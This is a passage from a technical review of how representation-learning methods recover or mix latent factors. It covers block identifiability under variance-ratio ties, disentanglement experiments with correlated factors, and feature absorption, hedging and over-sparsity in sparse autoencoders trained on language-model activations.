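where Λ is diagonal and contains each factor's variance in the first regime divided by its variance in the second. These ratios are the eigenvalues of M, and the eigenvectors determine how to undo A. If S is the mixing that remains afterwards, it satisfies

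$$(\lambda_j-\lambda_i)\,S_{ij}=0.$$

S_ij must therefore be zero unless factors i and j have the same variance ratio. This is the block lemma: factors with equal variance ratios form a block, and they can mix in any invertible way with each other but not with factors in other blocks.

Adding regimes can split the blocks. Suppose three factors have standard deviations (2, 4, 2) in the first regime, (1, 2, 2) in the second and (1, 1, 1) in the third. Between any two regimes, the standard deviations of two factors change by the same ratio, so those two regimes cannot separate that pair. The pair is different for each choice of two regimes, so no two factors have the same ratios throughout, and the three regimes together separate all three factors.

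The lemma treats a ratio of 1.05 as just as different from 1 as a ratio of 4 is. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues do warn that close ratios may cause trouble in practice, and a small calculation shows how much. Take three factors with variance ratios of 4, 1.05 and 1. Whiten the data with the second regime, so that its covariance is the identity matrix. Along the true factors, the covariance of the first regime would then be a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1.05 and 1. Suppose the estimate has an error of δ = 0.05 in each off-diagonal entry. For the last two factors, the estimated matrix is

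$$\begin{pmatrix}1.05&0.05\\0.05&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of such a matrix are rotated away from the true factors by an angle θ, where

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\delta}{\text{gap}}$$

and the gap is the difference between the two ratios. Here tan 2θ is 2, so the last two factors rotate into each other by about 32 degrees. The gap between either of them and the first factor is about 3, which gives a rotation of about 1 degree. With the same error, other gaps would give the following results:

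| Gap between ratios | Error ÷ gap | Rotation | Leak ε | Correlation with own factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 1° | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 22.5° | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 31.7° | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0 | – | 45° | 1 | 0.71 |

Permutation recovery has clearly failed for the last two factors. Block recovery holds to a good approximation, since the last two units together explain more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in those factors. MCC for all three factors is still 0.90.

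Whether factors can be separated depends on the ratio of the error to the gap. The error that rotates the two single factors into each other would have to be about 59 times larger to rotate the first factor into either of them by the same angle. Li and colleagues' spectral threshold for dependent noise also depends on the size of a disturbance relative to a gap.

The error shrinks slowly with more data. If the covariance of the second regime is known, an error of about 0.05 between the last two factors is typical for 420 Gaussian samples. Reducing their leak to 0.1 requires an error of 0.005, which takes about 42,000 samples. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. A real estimate also has errors in the diagonal entries, and with 420 samples these are at least as large as the gap. The 32-degree angle is therefore only an illustration, and the actual angle would vary greatly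 between samples.

A tie between eigenvalues can also make it unclear which factors belong to the learned group. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) analyses an idealised encoder with k uncorrelated units, trained to give related observations similar outputs. Training determines only the space that the units span, which consists of the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and k is 2, the learned space must contain the first direction, but its second direction can be any mixture of the two tied ones. If k were 3, the space would be fully determined despite the tie, because it would contain both tied directions.

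### Tests with finite samples

Most theorems about blocks assume unlimited data. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, note that estimation has received much less attention than identifiability. Their method recovers the factors from noisy samples more accurately than the alternatives they tried, both on artificial data and on partly artificial data about proteins in single cells. But it assumes that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known, and that the factors act on the sensors in perpendicular directions. These assumptions remove much of the ambiguity that creates blocks.

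*Beyond identifiability* (2026) is closer to the near-tie problem. It uses sample covariances in place of the true ones in each environment and proves error bounds for the result. One step determines how many dimensions several environments share. With exact covariances, this number could be found by counting the nonzero eigenvalues of a certain matrix. Sampling error makes the zero eigenvalues slightly nonzero, so the method counts only those above a threshold. It can therefore miss a real but weak shared direction, just as noise can hide a small gap between ratios.

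Balsells-Rodas and colleagues ran their experiments in the same setting as the block lemma. As the number of factors grew, their method kept a high MCC on artificial data without added noise, while methods based on variational autoencoders got worse. MCC can't show whether the autoencoder methods mixed factors only within blocks or across all blocks.

A direct test would keep the sample size fixed, shrink the gap between two ratios step by step, and report both MCC for single factors and R² for each group. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used exactly this design. The best evidence that groups can be recovered from finite samples is still the simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which tested content as a group and not the factors inside it.

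### What a block can be used for

A recovered block contains all the information about its factors, so it can be used to predict anything that depends on them, though the predictor may have to be nonlinear because block recovery allows any invertible distortion. A block also allows interventions on the group as a whole. For example, replacing the units for circuit A in one recording's representation with those from another recording gives the first recording with circuit A in the state it had in the second. Li and colleagues describe such blocks as causal modules, as opposed to single causal variables.

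A single unit inside a block has no such meaning. In the near-tie example, raising one of the two mixed units by 1 while holding the other units fixed changes one factor by 0.85 and the other by 0.53. If an outcome then changes, the experiment can't show which factor was responsible. The block also can't show whether one of its factors causes another, because answering that requires separating the factors first.

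With one-way mixing, a unit can measure one factor cleanly and still be a poor way to change that factor alone. After soft interventions, for example, the units might be T and I + aT, where T is the temperature and I is the current. The first unit measures only the temperature, but raising it by 1 while holding the second fixed raises the temperature by 1 and also changes the current by −a. Raising the second unit while holding the first fixed changes only the current, even though that unit's value depends on both factors.

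## At what point do trained encoders start to mix known factors?

Researchers can measure mixing in a trained encoder if they know the factors behind its training data, for example because they rendered the images themselves. Such experiments have found no common point at which mixing begins. Some encoders mixed independent factors, while others separated factors with a correlation of about 0.8. An encoder can mix factors because the data violate a theorem's assumptions, because training misses the solution that the theorem guarantees, or because there are too few samples. Only some experiments can distinguish these causes.

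### Independent factors

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,000 models on images whose factors were independent, which makes their results a useful baseline. Four of the seven data sets were standard: dSprites (simple white shapes), Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room), Cars3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of the painting *The Scream*. All six methods were variational autoencoders with ten units and an added penalty or constraint meant to keep the units separate.

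On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, so two runs with the same data and settings could differ greatly in how much they mixed the factors. Settings that scored best with one seed matched or beat a random choice 81 per cent of the time with another seed, but only 55 per cent of the time on a different data set and metric.

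An encoder of this type outputs a mean and a spread for each unit, and training uses random samples from that range. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated, as intended, but the means, which researchers use as the representation, usually became more correlated. Independence alone doesn't identify the factors, so there was no guaranteed solution for training to find, and more images alone wouldn't have helped.

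### One correlated pair

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to find out what happens when two factors are correlated. They scaled both factors to run from 0 to 1 and drew pairs of values that differ by t with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, σ = 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 give factor correlations ρ of roughly 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

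They ran the same six methods without labels, with six settings and five seeds each. The correlated factors were object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, orientation and horizontal position in dSprites, and two movements of a robot arm in MPI3D. The table shows how hard it was to separate the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets. Higher numbers mean more mixing.

| Approximate ρ | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
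|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.11 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.15) |
| 0.2 | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.15) |
| 0.4 | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| 0.8 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.20 (0.16) |

Mixing increased gradually on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. Even the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at ρ ≈ 0.8 used two units that each mixed size and angle. One changed them along the line of the correlation and the other at right angles to it, so the pair resembled a 45-degree rotation of the two factors.

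Träuble and colleagues also proved why this happens. A standard variational autoencoder assumes that its units are independent. If the units match the true factors, the model generates every combination of size and angle, including combinations that are rare in the data. It therefore fits the data worse than a model with suitably mixed units. For two Gaussian factors, the best separated model loses

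$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

in average log-likelihood per image, which is 0.02 at ρ = 0.2, 0.09 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.51 at ρ = 0.8. In theory, then, permutation recovery breaks down at any nonzero correlation. In practice, other biases of the architecture and the training probably outweigh the small loss at low correlations, which would explain the gradual increase. The cause is the violated assumption of independence. Better optimisation or more data would only strengthen the preference for mixing.

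### Repair with labels or paired images

A few labels undid much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed units to the two factors, then replaced the units with the regression's predictions. At ρ ≈ 0.4 on Shapes3D, 100 labels reduced the mixing score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the other pairs' score of 0.08. At ρ ≈ 0.8, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. The two units together must therefore have kept much of the information about both factors, so the encoder came closer to block recovery than to permutation recovery. The repair failed when more than two units were mixed or when a factor had no natural order, as with colour, though a nonlinear regression helped in these cases.

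Models trained on paired images did better. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one factor, without labeling which one. When that factor was one of the correlated two, they drew its new value from the values that normally occur with the other, so the pairs preserved the correlation. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, even at ρ ≈ 0.8. Strong correlation therefore doesn't rule out permutation recovery if the factors change one at a time in the training data.

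*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot be encoded in independent groups of units, even with full supervision. Requiring only conditional independence during training avoided this problem.

### Several correlated pairs

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models and correlated up to three pairs of factors at once. They used σ = 0.1 (ρ ≈ 0.94) for these pairs and tested the encoders on images with uncorrelated factors. The table gives the median DCI-D for a β-VAE, a common type of variational autoencoder, with and without a penalty they propose.

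| Data set and method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Shapes3D, with penalty | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – |
| dSprites, with penalty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| MPI3D, with penalty | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The β-VAE's DCI-D score fell abruptly when one pair of factors was correlated on dSprites, two pairs on Shapes3D and three on MPI3D. The unchanged score with one correlated pair on Shapes3D doesn't prove that the encoder kept those two factors separate. An encoder that separates four of six factors perfectly and mixes the other two evenly still scores 0.87. Träuble and colleagues also warn that a score for all factors can miss a single mixed pair.

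The extra penalty replaces the assumption of independent factors with a weaker one, that every combination of two factors' values is possible, however rare. The penalty improved all the scores but didn't stop the decline. At σ = 0.1, a combination that lies half the range away from the correlation line is about 270,000 times rarer than one on the line, and the most extreme combinations practically never occur. The weaker assumption may therefore hold for the distribution even though a realistic training set won't include every combination. As a result, this experiment can't distinguish a decline caused by a violated assumption from one caused by too few samples.

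Another method's score hardly declined. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. Its training objective rewards units that can be recombined into valid images and doesn't penalise correlation. The paper describes the setting as "0.1 correlation", but it follows the procedure of Roth and colleagues, in which 0.1 is the value of σ and makes the correlation very strong. The study used three seeds, and the scores varied by about as much as they fell, so the small decline may be due to chance.

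Three pairs with ρ ≈ 0.94 thus roughly halved one method's score and barely affected another's on the same images, so no single value of ρ can serve as a breakdown point for encoders in general. A more recent sweep, *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026), also found that the method matters more as correlation grows, with its full method increasing its lead over two simplified versions on coloured images of clothing.

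### A real optical experiment

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested encoders on data from a real tunnel fitted with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers, light sensors and a camera. The five true factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set these factors themselves, so they could satisfy each method's assumptions about them. The main remaining source of violations was the real map from the factors to the images and sensor readings. For comparison, they built a simulator that produces similar data without noise. A small network trained with labels predicted the factors from real images with an R² of 0.976, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

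The first test used the contrastive method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, which should recover each factor separately when given interventions on each one. With 60,000 images, its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.89 on simulated data but 0.29 on real data. A rotation that mixed five independent factors evenly would score 0.45. This comparison is rough because the factors here were correlated, but the encoder had probably lost or distorted information as well as mixing it. In a separate search over 54 combinations of settings, none averaged above 0.36.

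Both tests used the same number of images and the same training procedure, so the real generating map must have caused the failure. Gamella and colleagues blame noise, because the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image. This is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out fine reflections from the polariser frames, so noise isn't the only difference. They also point out that noise can increase the number of samples needed to detect an intervention, and the experiment doesn't show whether more data could have overcome the failure. It also compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether the MCC would fall gradually or abruptly as noise increases.

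A second method learns from several views of the same moment, such as an image and a sensor reading, and should recover, as a block, the factors that the views share. It recovered the three colours reasonably well from the images and light sensors, even though different colour settings could produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover a polariser angle from the images and the matching angle sensor, although this case satisfied the assumption. The results were similar on simulated data, so noise was not the main problem. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993. This suggests that the method failed because it trains without labels, though they couldn't rule out a shortage of samples.

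The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labeled with the factor an experimenter changed at each step. On average, the units assigned to a factor predicted it with an R² of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while other pairings of units and factors reached 0.62 and 0.64. Noise can't be the main reason for the low scores here either, but the experiment can't show whether the cause is a poor fit between the method and the generating map, failed training, or too few samples.

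### Realistic scenes and too few environments

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a benchmark of 24 simulated scenes whose factors are known. The scenes include physical experiments, robots and traffic. They trained encoders on three physical scenes without ensuring that the data met each method's assumptions. The averages were as follows.

| Method | MCC for single factors | R² for the group |
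|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods without labels retained most of the information about the factors as a group but didn't separate them. This is expected for contrastive learning and multiview, because their theorems guarantee only block recovery. Sufficient change should separate single factors, but it requires 2n + 1 environments, and these scenes had only four. Mechanism sparsity didn't separate the factors either, and it also lost most of the information about them as a group. Its theorem assumes a sparse causal graph, which Chen and colleagues hadn't imposed.

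To test whether the number of environments mattered, they generated a new version of the scene in which a cylinder compresses a spring, this time with enough environments to meet the theorem's requirement for sufficient change. MCC was clearly higher than on the original version. The new version has 40,040 images and the benchmark lists about 40,000 for the original, so a larger sample is unlikely to explain the gain. This is good evidence that having too few environments caused at least part of the original failure. But they compared only two conditions, so it is unclear whether recovery improves with each added environment or only once the requirement is met.

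Incorrect environment labels did much more damage than missing environments. On images of people in rooms, training on one room instead of four slightly reduced the sufficient change method's scores. When Chen and colleagues gave the method the wrong room labels, its R² was −6.8, far worse than always predicting the average. R² averaged about 0.28 across the two conditions with correct labels, so recovery was already poor.

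Five video methods did worse than most image methods. On a scene of falling objects and one of a robot, none had an MCC above 0.26, while R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Smaller objects may explain the lower R² in the falling scene, but the experiment doesn't isolate the causes of the low MCC.

### Training and sample size

The same data and theory can also give different results depending on how a training objective is estimated. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) trained encoders on pairs of rendered images with causally related factors. Most of these factors were recoverable up to a linear map and a shift. The formula for estimating the entropy term in the loss affected how consistently this worked and how much irrelevant information, such as object position, stayed in the units. Since the images were the same, these differences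 came from the training procedure, not from a violated assumption about the data.

*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) trained encoders on artificial time series with five factors and five observed variables, varying the difficulty of the generating map and the number of samples. With about 65,000 samples from 256 environments, the two versions of its method had an MCC of 0.95 and 0.94, while earlier methods scored between 0.23 and 0.76. Every method did better when the generating map had one layer instead of three. The new method's guarantee covers both maps, so its lower score on the deeper map must come from imperfect training or limited data. One version was more sensitive to sample size, and limited data partly explains why it was worse at finding the causal links between factors at the same moment.

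Theory offers only rough guidance on how many samples are enough. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives the requirement

$$n\propto\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{e^2\Delta}$$

for reaching an MCC of at least 1 − e with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of samples, d the number of factors, and Δ a measure of how much the environments differ. Quadrupling the data should therefore halve the error e. Jiang argues that no method can do better, which seems doubtful when MCC measures the error. In linear ICA, leaks typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, and the shortfall in MCC shrinks with the square of the leak, so quadrupling the data should cut the shortfall to a quarter.

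Jiang's simulations didn't show the predicted improvement with more data either. At the rate the error fell in the most favourable of 15 configurations, a hundred times more data would reduce it by less than 1 per cent, instead of the predicted 90 per cent. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation. If that is right, collecting more data won't reduce mixing much until the training procedure improves.

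## When do sparse autoencoders merge distinct features?

The encoders in the previous section compress images into a handful of units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead rewrite the activations of a neural network, usually a language model, using many more units than the activations have dimensions. Researchers use them because networks seem to represent concepts as directions in activation space. A network can fit in more directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If each activation is a sum of the directions of a few active factors, an SAE that finds a sparse enough description should find those factors. SAE researchers usually call the true factors "features" and the learned units "latents". But the sparsest description isn't always the true one, because when two factors often occur together, a single unit for the combination can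 be sparser than a separate unit for each.

### Why the objective can favour a mixture

An SAE turns an activation vector x into non-negative units u₁ to u_m, each with its own direction d_j, and rebuilds x from them as x̂ = Σ u_j d_j, usually plus a constant bias. The standard version minimises

$$\text{E}\Bigl[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j u_j\Bigr].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most units at zero, and λ sets its weight. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the units and lengthening the directions.

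*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the example of a factor a for "starts with S" and a factor b for the word "short", which never occurs without a. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each factor has strength 1 when active. The table compares the L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, for two possible pairs of directions.

| Active factors | Directions a and b | Directions a and (a + b)/√2 |
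|---|---|---|
| a alone | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 1.41 |

Both pairs reconstruct every input exactly, so any positive λ favours the pair on the right. Its combined direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with b. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the unit for the specific factor absorbs part of the general one. (In their own proof the directions don't have a fixed length, so the combined unit costs 1 instead of 1.41.)

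There is also a downhill path from the separated solution to the absorbed one. If the direction for b becomes b + δa, rescaled to length 1, the penalty when both factors are active is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Training that starts from the true factors would therefore still drift towards absorption.

Which unit counts as mixed depends on whether one looks at directions or activations. One unit has a direction that combines a ("starts with S") and b ("short"), but it is active exactly when b is present, so it detects "short" perfectly. The other unit has the correct direction for a but is inactive when b is present, so it detects "starts with S, except in 'short'". Researchers who test SAEs often compute MCC from the cosines between learned and true directions instead of from the correlations between units and factors.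 If a occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and b in 5 per cent, the absorbed pair has a direction-based MCC of 0.85 and an activation-based MCC of 0.93.

Chanin and colleagues trained four-unit SAEs on four perpendicular factors with these frequencies. The SAE recovered all four factors when they were independent. When b occurred only with a, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and kept the other two factors separate. Its unit for a missed a fifth of the cases where a occurred.

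Absorption was partial when the factors were less tightly linked. If the strength of *a* varied, a single combined unit could no longer match the ratio of *a* to *b*, so the unit for *a* stayed weakly active, for example at 0.22 when *a* had strength 1. If *b* occurred without *a* in 5 per cent of its cases, the unit for *a* fell to 0.67 when both were active.

The same pattern appears in language models. In one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, a unit responds to most words that begin with S but not to "short", which activates a more specific unit instead. The specific unit's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's, but the unit is about five times as active. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the specific unit's direction, the unit no longer had a significant effect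 on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their test covers only first letters and counts a case only if the main unit is completely off and one other unit clearly dominates, so they think it underestimates the true rate.

### Splitting, composition and hedging

In feature splitting, which Chanin and colleagues credit to Bricken and colleagues (2023), a wider SAE replaces a general unit with several specific ones. For example, one SAE has separate units for words that begin with a lower-case l and words that begin with a capital L. This need not be a problem, since the two units together cover the general factor and either level of description may be useful. Absorption, however, leaves a gap in what a unit detects that nobody would expect from the unit's typical examples.

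Composition combines factors when neither implies the other. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a unit for "red triangle" in place of separate units for "red" and "triangle", an idea they take from Wattenberg and Viégas. Suppose every object has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. Separate units need 20 directions and have an L1 penalty of 2 per object. Composed units reduce the penalty to 1.41 but need 100 directions. An SAE therefore needs spare units to learn them, but the colours and shapes don't have to be correlated.

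Hedging occurs when there are too few units. *Feature Hedging* (2025) illustrates it with an SAE that has only one unit for two factors, where a again occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and b in a fifth of those. If the SAE has no bias, the best direction for the single unit is the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mixed unit's direction is a + 0.24b. A unit for a alone would leave an average squared error of 0.05, because it never reconstructs b. The mixed unit lowers the error to 0.038, so the leak from b comes from the reconstruction term and not from the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because b occurs only together with a, so including it doesn't make the unit active more often. If the two factors tend to exclude each other, the coefficient on b is negative instead.

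Absorption and hedging thus respond differently to changes in the SAE. Extra units relieve hedging but make absorption more common.

### Too few active units

An SAE can also mix factors when it has enough units but too few can be active at once. Many recent SAEs have no L1 penalty. One common type, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch, so that an average of k units stay active per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested what happens when k is lower than the average number of active factors.

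Their smallest model has five perpendicular factors in 20 dimensions. Each is active in 40 per cent of inputs, so two are active on average. One factor, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. With k = 2, the SAE recovered all five factors. With k = 1.8, the unit for each of the other four factors also picked up some of f₀, but none of the remaining three, even though training started from the correct solution.

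This happens because some active factors no longer get a unit of their own. If f₁ is active, f₀ is more likely than usual to be active too, so adding a little of f₀ to the direction for f₁ reduces the average error. With a correlation of −0.4, the four units picked up a negative amount of f₀. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping k at 1.8. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation and increased with its strength, and there was no mixing at zero correlation. When they kept the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and lowered k from 2 to 1.7, mixing grew steadily. Below 1.7, the units barely resembled the true factors.

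Permutation recovery therefore failed with just 10 per cent too few active units, but only when the factors were correlated. This breakdown point is for five perpendicular factors, so it can't be assumed to apply to a language model.

The researchers also prove that the separated solution isn't even a local minimum if some inputs have more active factors than the SAE may use units. Their proof requires only that factors sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated. This seems to conflict with the finding that the trained SAEs don't mix uncorrelated factors, since two independent factors that are each active in 40 per cent of inputs still occur together in 16 per cent. The likely explanation is that the trained SAEs have a bias, while the SAE in the proof does not. A bias can add the average amount of each missing factor to every reconstruction, which leaves only deviations from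 the average, and for independent factors these are uncorrelated.

The bias would also explain the negative mixing, which the proof doesn't. In the proof, the reduction in error from adding a small amount of factor j to unit i is proportional to the average product of the two factors' strengths. Strengths are never negative, so by this formula only a positive amount can reduce the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret the formula as allowing a negative amount when factors tend to exclude each other, but this doesn't follow without a bias.

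In a larger model with 50 factors, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with k = 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the exact true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same k. Anyone who chose between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Setting k too high also caused mixing, but many units were still correct at k = 18, whereas every unit was affected at k = 5. When k was gradually lowered from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct factors, but when k was raised from 2 to 11, many units were still incorrect at the end.

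### Choosing the sparsity level

Nobody knows how many factors are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the absolute cosine between two learned directions, averaged over all pairs. If two units both contain an amount γ of the same unwanted factor, their directions have a cosine of γ² even when the intended factors are perpendicular. Less mixing should therefore mean a lower average. In the model with 50 factors, the average was lowest at the correct level of 11.

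They then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once fewer than about 200 units were active per token. The SAEs also did best in tests with labelled text when around 200 units were active. Most public SAEs in a collection they examined have fewer than 100 active units, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The language-model results fit the simulations, but they don't show that hedging is the cause. Absorption also produces overlapping directions (a and (a + b)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71) and becomes more common in sparser SAEs, so either hedging or absorption could raise the average overlap.

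The measure is also insensitive to small leaks. In 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma-2-2b's activations, random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018. If every unit contained the same unwanted factor with a leak coefficient of 0.1, the average would rise only to about 0.020.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out levels that are clearly too low. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the curve was almost flat over a wide range. In another layer, an SAE with 750 active units seemed too dense for some factors and too sparse for others. A single number for the whole SAE may therefore not suit all its units.

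### When recovery is guaranteed

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the question mathematically for a simplified SAE that has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the same directions to read the activations and to rebuild them. The factors are independent, and each is inactive with probability S. The activations are x = Wz, where z contains the factors' values and the columns of W are their directions. The SAE computes ReLU(Vx) for some matrix V.

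They prove that as the sparsity S approaches 1, V = Wᵀ becomes an optimal solution and recovers every factor, provided that the SAE has at least as many units as there are factors and no two factors' directions have a positive cosine. In this limit, almost every nonempty input has exactly one active factor. That factor's unit responds at full strength. Every other unit receives that strength multiplied by a cosine that is zero or negative, so the ReLU sets its output to zero.

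The condition on the directions is stricter than low interference, because no two directions can have a positive cosine. If two had a cosine of 0.1, each factor would also activate the other's unit at a tenth of its strength. A bias could suppress this, but the simplified SAE has none. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can meet this condition, for example all the axes and their opposites. It therefore can't hold when there are many times more factors than dimensions, which is the case SAEs are meant for. Cui and colleagues' simulation has 200 factors in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. It still shows the predicted trend, with each unit responding to fewer factors as S increases.

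When several factors are active at once, the same solution can distort their strengths. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three factors have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The SAE's units then have activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. In another example, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0. They call the reduction in strength feature shrinking and the drop to zero feature vanishing.

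In the example with opposite directions, the activation contains only the difference between the two strengths, 1.0 and 0.8, so strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same vector. The individual strengths are already lost in the activation, rather than mixed by the SAE.

Another of their theorems states that the solution is unique in the sparse limit when there are as many units as factors. This fails in at least one case without a sparsity penalty. Suppose four factors point in the positive and negative directions of a plane's two axes. Four units pointing in the same directions reconstruct every point exactly, but so do four units turned by 45 degrees. This is the rotation problem from the first section. An L1 penalty would rule out the turned units, because each factor would activate two of them at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41 instead of 1. Sparsity therefore helps identify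 factors that occur alone, although it favours absorption when one factor always accompanies another.

An older theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite from 2003, does allow small positive cosines. It assumes that the directions are already known and asks when an activation has only one sparse description. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, a description is certain to be the sparsest one if its number of active factors is below

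$$\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

For μ = 0.15, the theorem guarantees that the sparsest description is the true one only when at most three factors are active. With more active factors, the sparsest description may still be the true one.

### Trained SAEs that neither recover nor merge

All of these results are about the best solution to some objective, which training may not reach. A research agenda by Lionel Levine includes a proof that when a factor b occurs only with another factor a, the best dictionary is the absorbed pair, a and (a + b)/√2. The agenda also specifies an experiment to map where trained SAEs recover the true factors and where they merge them. The experiment covers 165 combinations of three settings: the share of factor pairs that are nested in this way, the weight λ of the L1 penalty, and the number of units.

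In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran ten of the 165 combinations with 20 random starts each. The data contain 256 factors with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each factor is active in one in 32 inputs, except that nested factors also need their partners to be active and so appear in only one in 1,024. A factor counts as matched if it has its own unit with a cosine of at least 0.95, and full recovery means that all 256 are matched. A unit counts as merging two factors if its direction is within 0.05 of some combination of them and isn't too close to either one.

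None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the factors, and none had a merged unit. The table shows six of the ten combinations. The median cosine is the median of the cosine similarities between each true factor and its most similar unit.

| Nested pairs | λ | Units | Median cosine | Factors matched | Share of units active, relative to factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% | 15 times |
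| half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% | 13 times |
| half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.5% | 19 times |
| half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% | 20 times |
| all | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% | 28 times |
| half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 10 times |

A set of 256 random directions would give a median cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned something about the factors. But a cosine of 0.71 is no better than a single leak of 1 would give. The reconstructions were still almost perfect. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

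These SAEs mixed the factors thoroughly, even though no units met the criterion for merging. That criterion covers only blends of two factors, so a unit that blends ten doesn't meet it. The mixing didn't take the specific form that the theory of absorption predicts.

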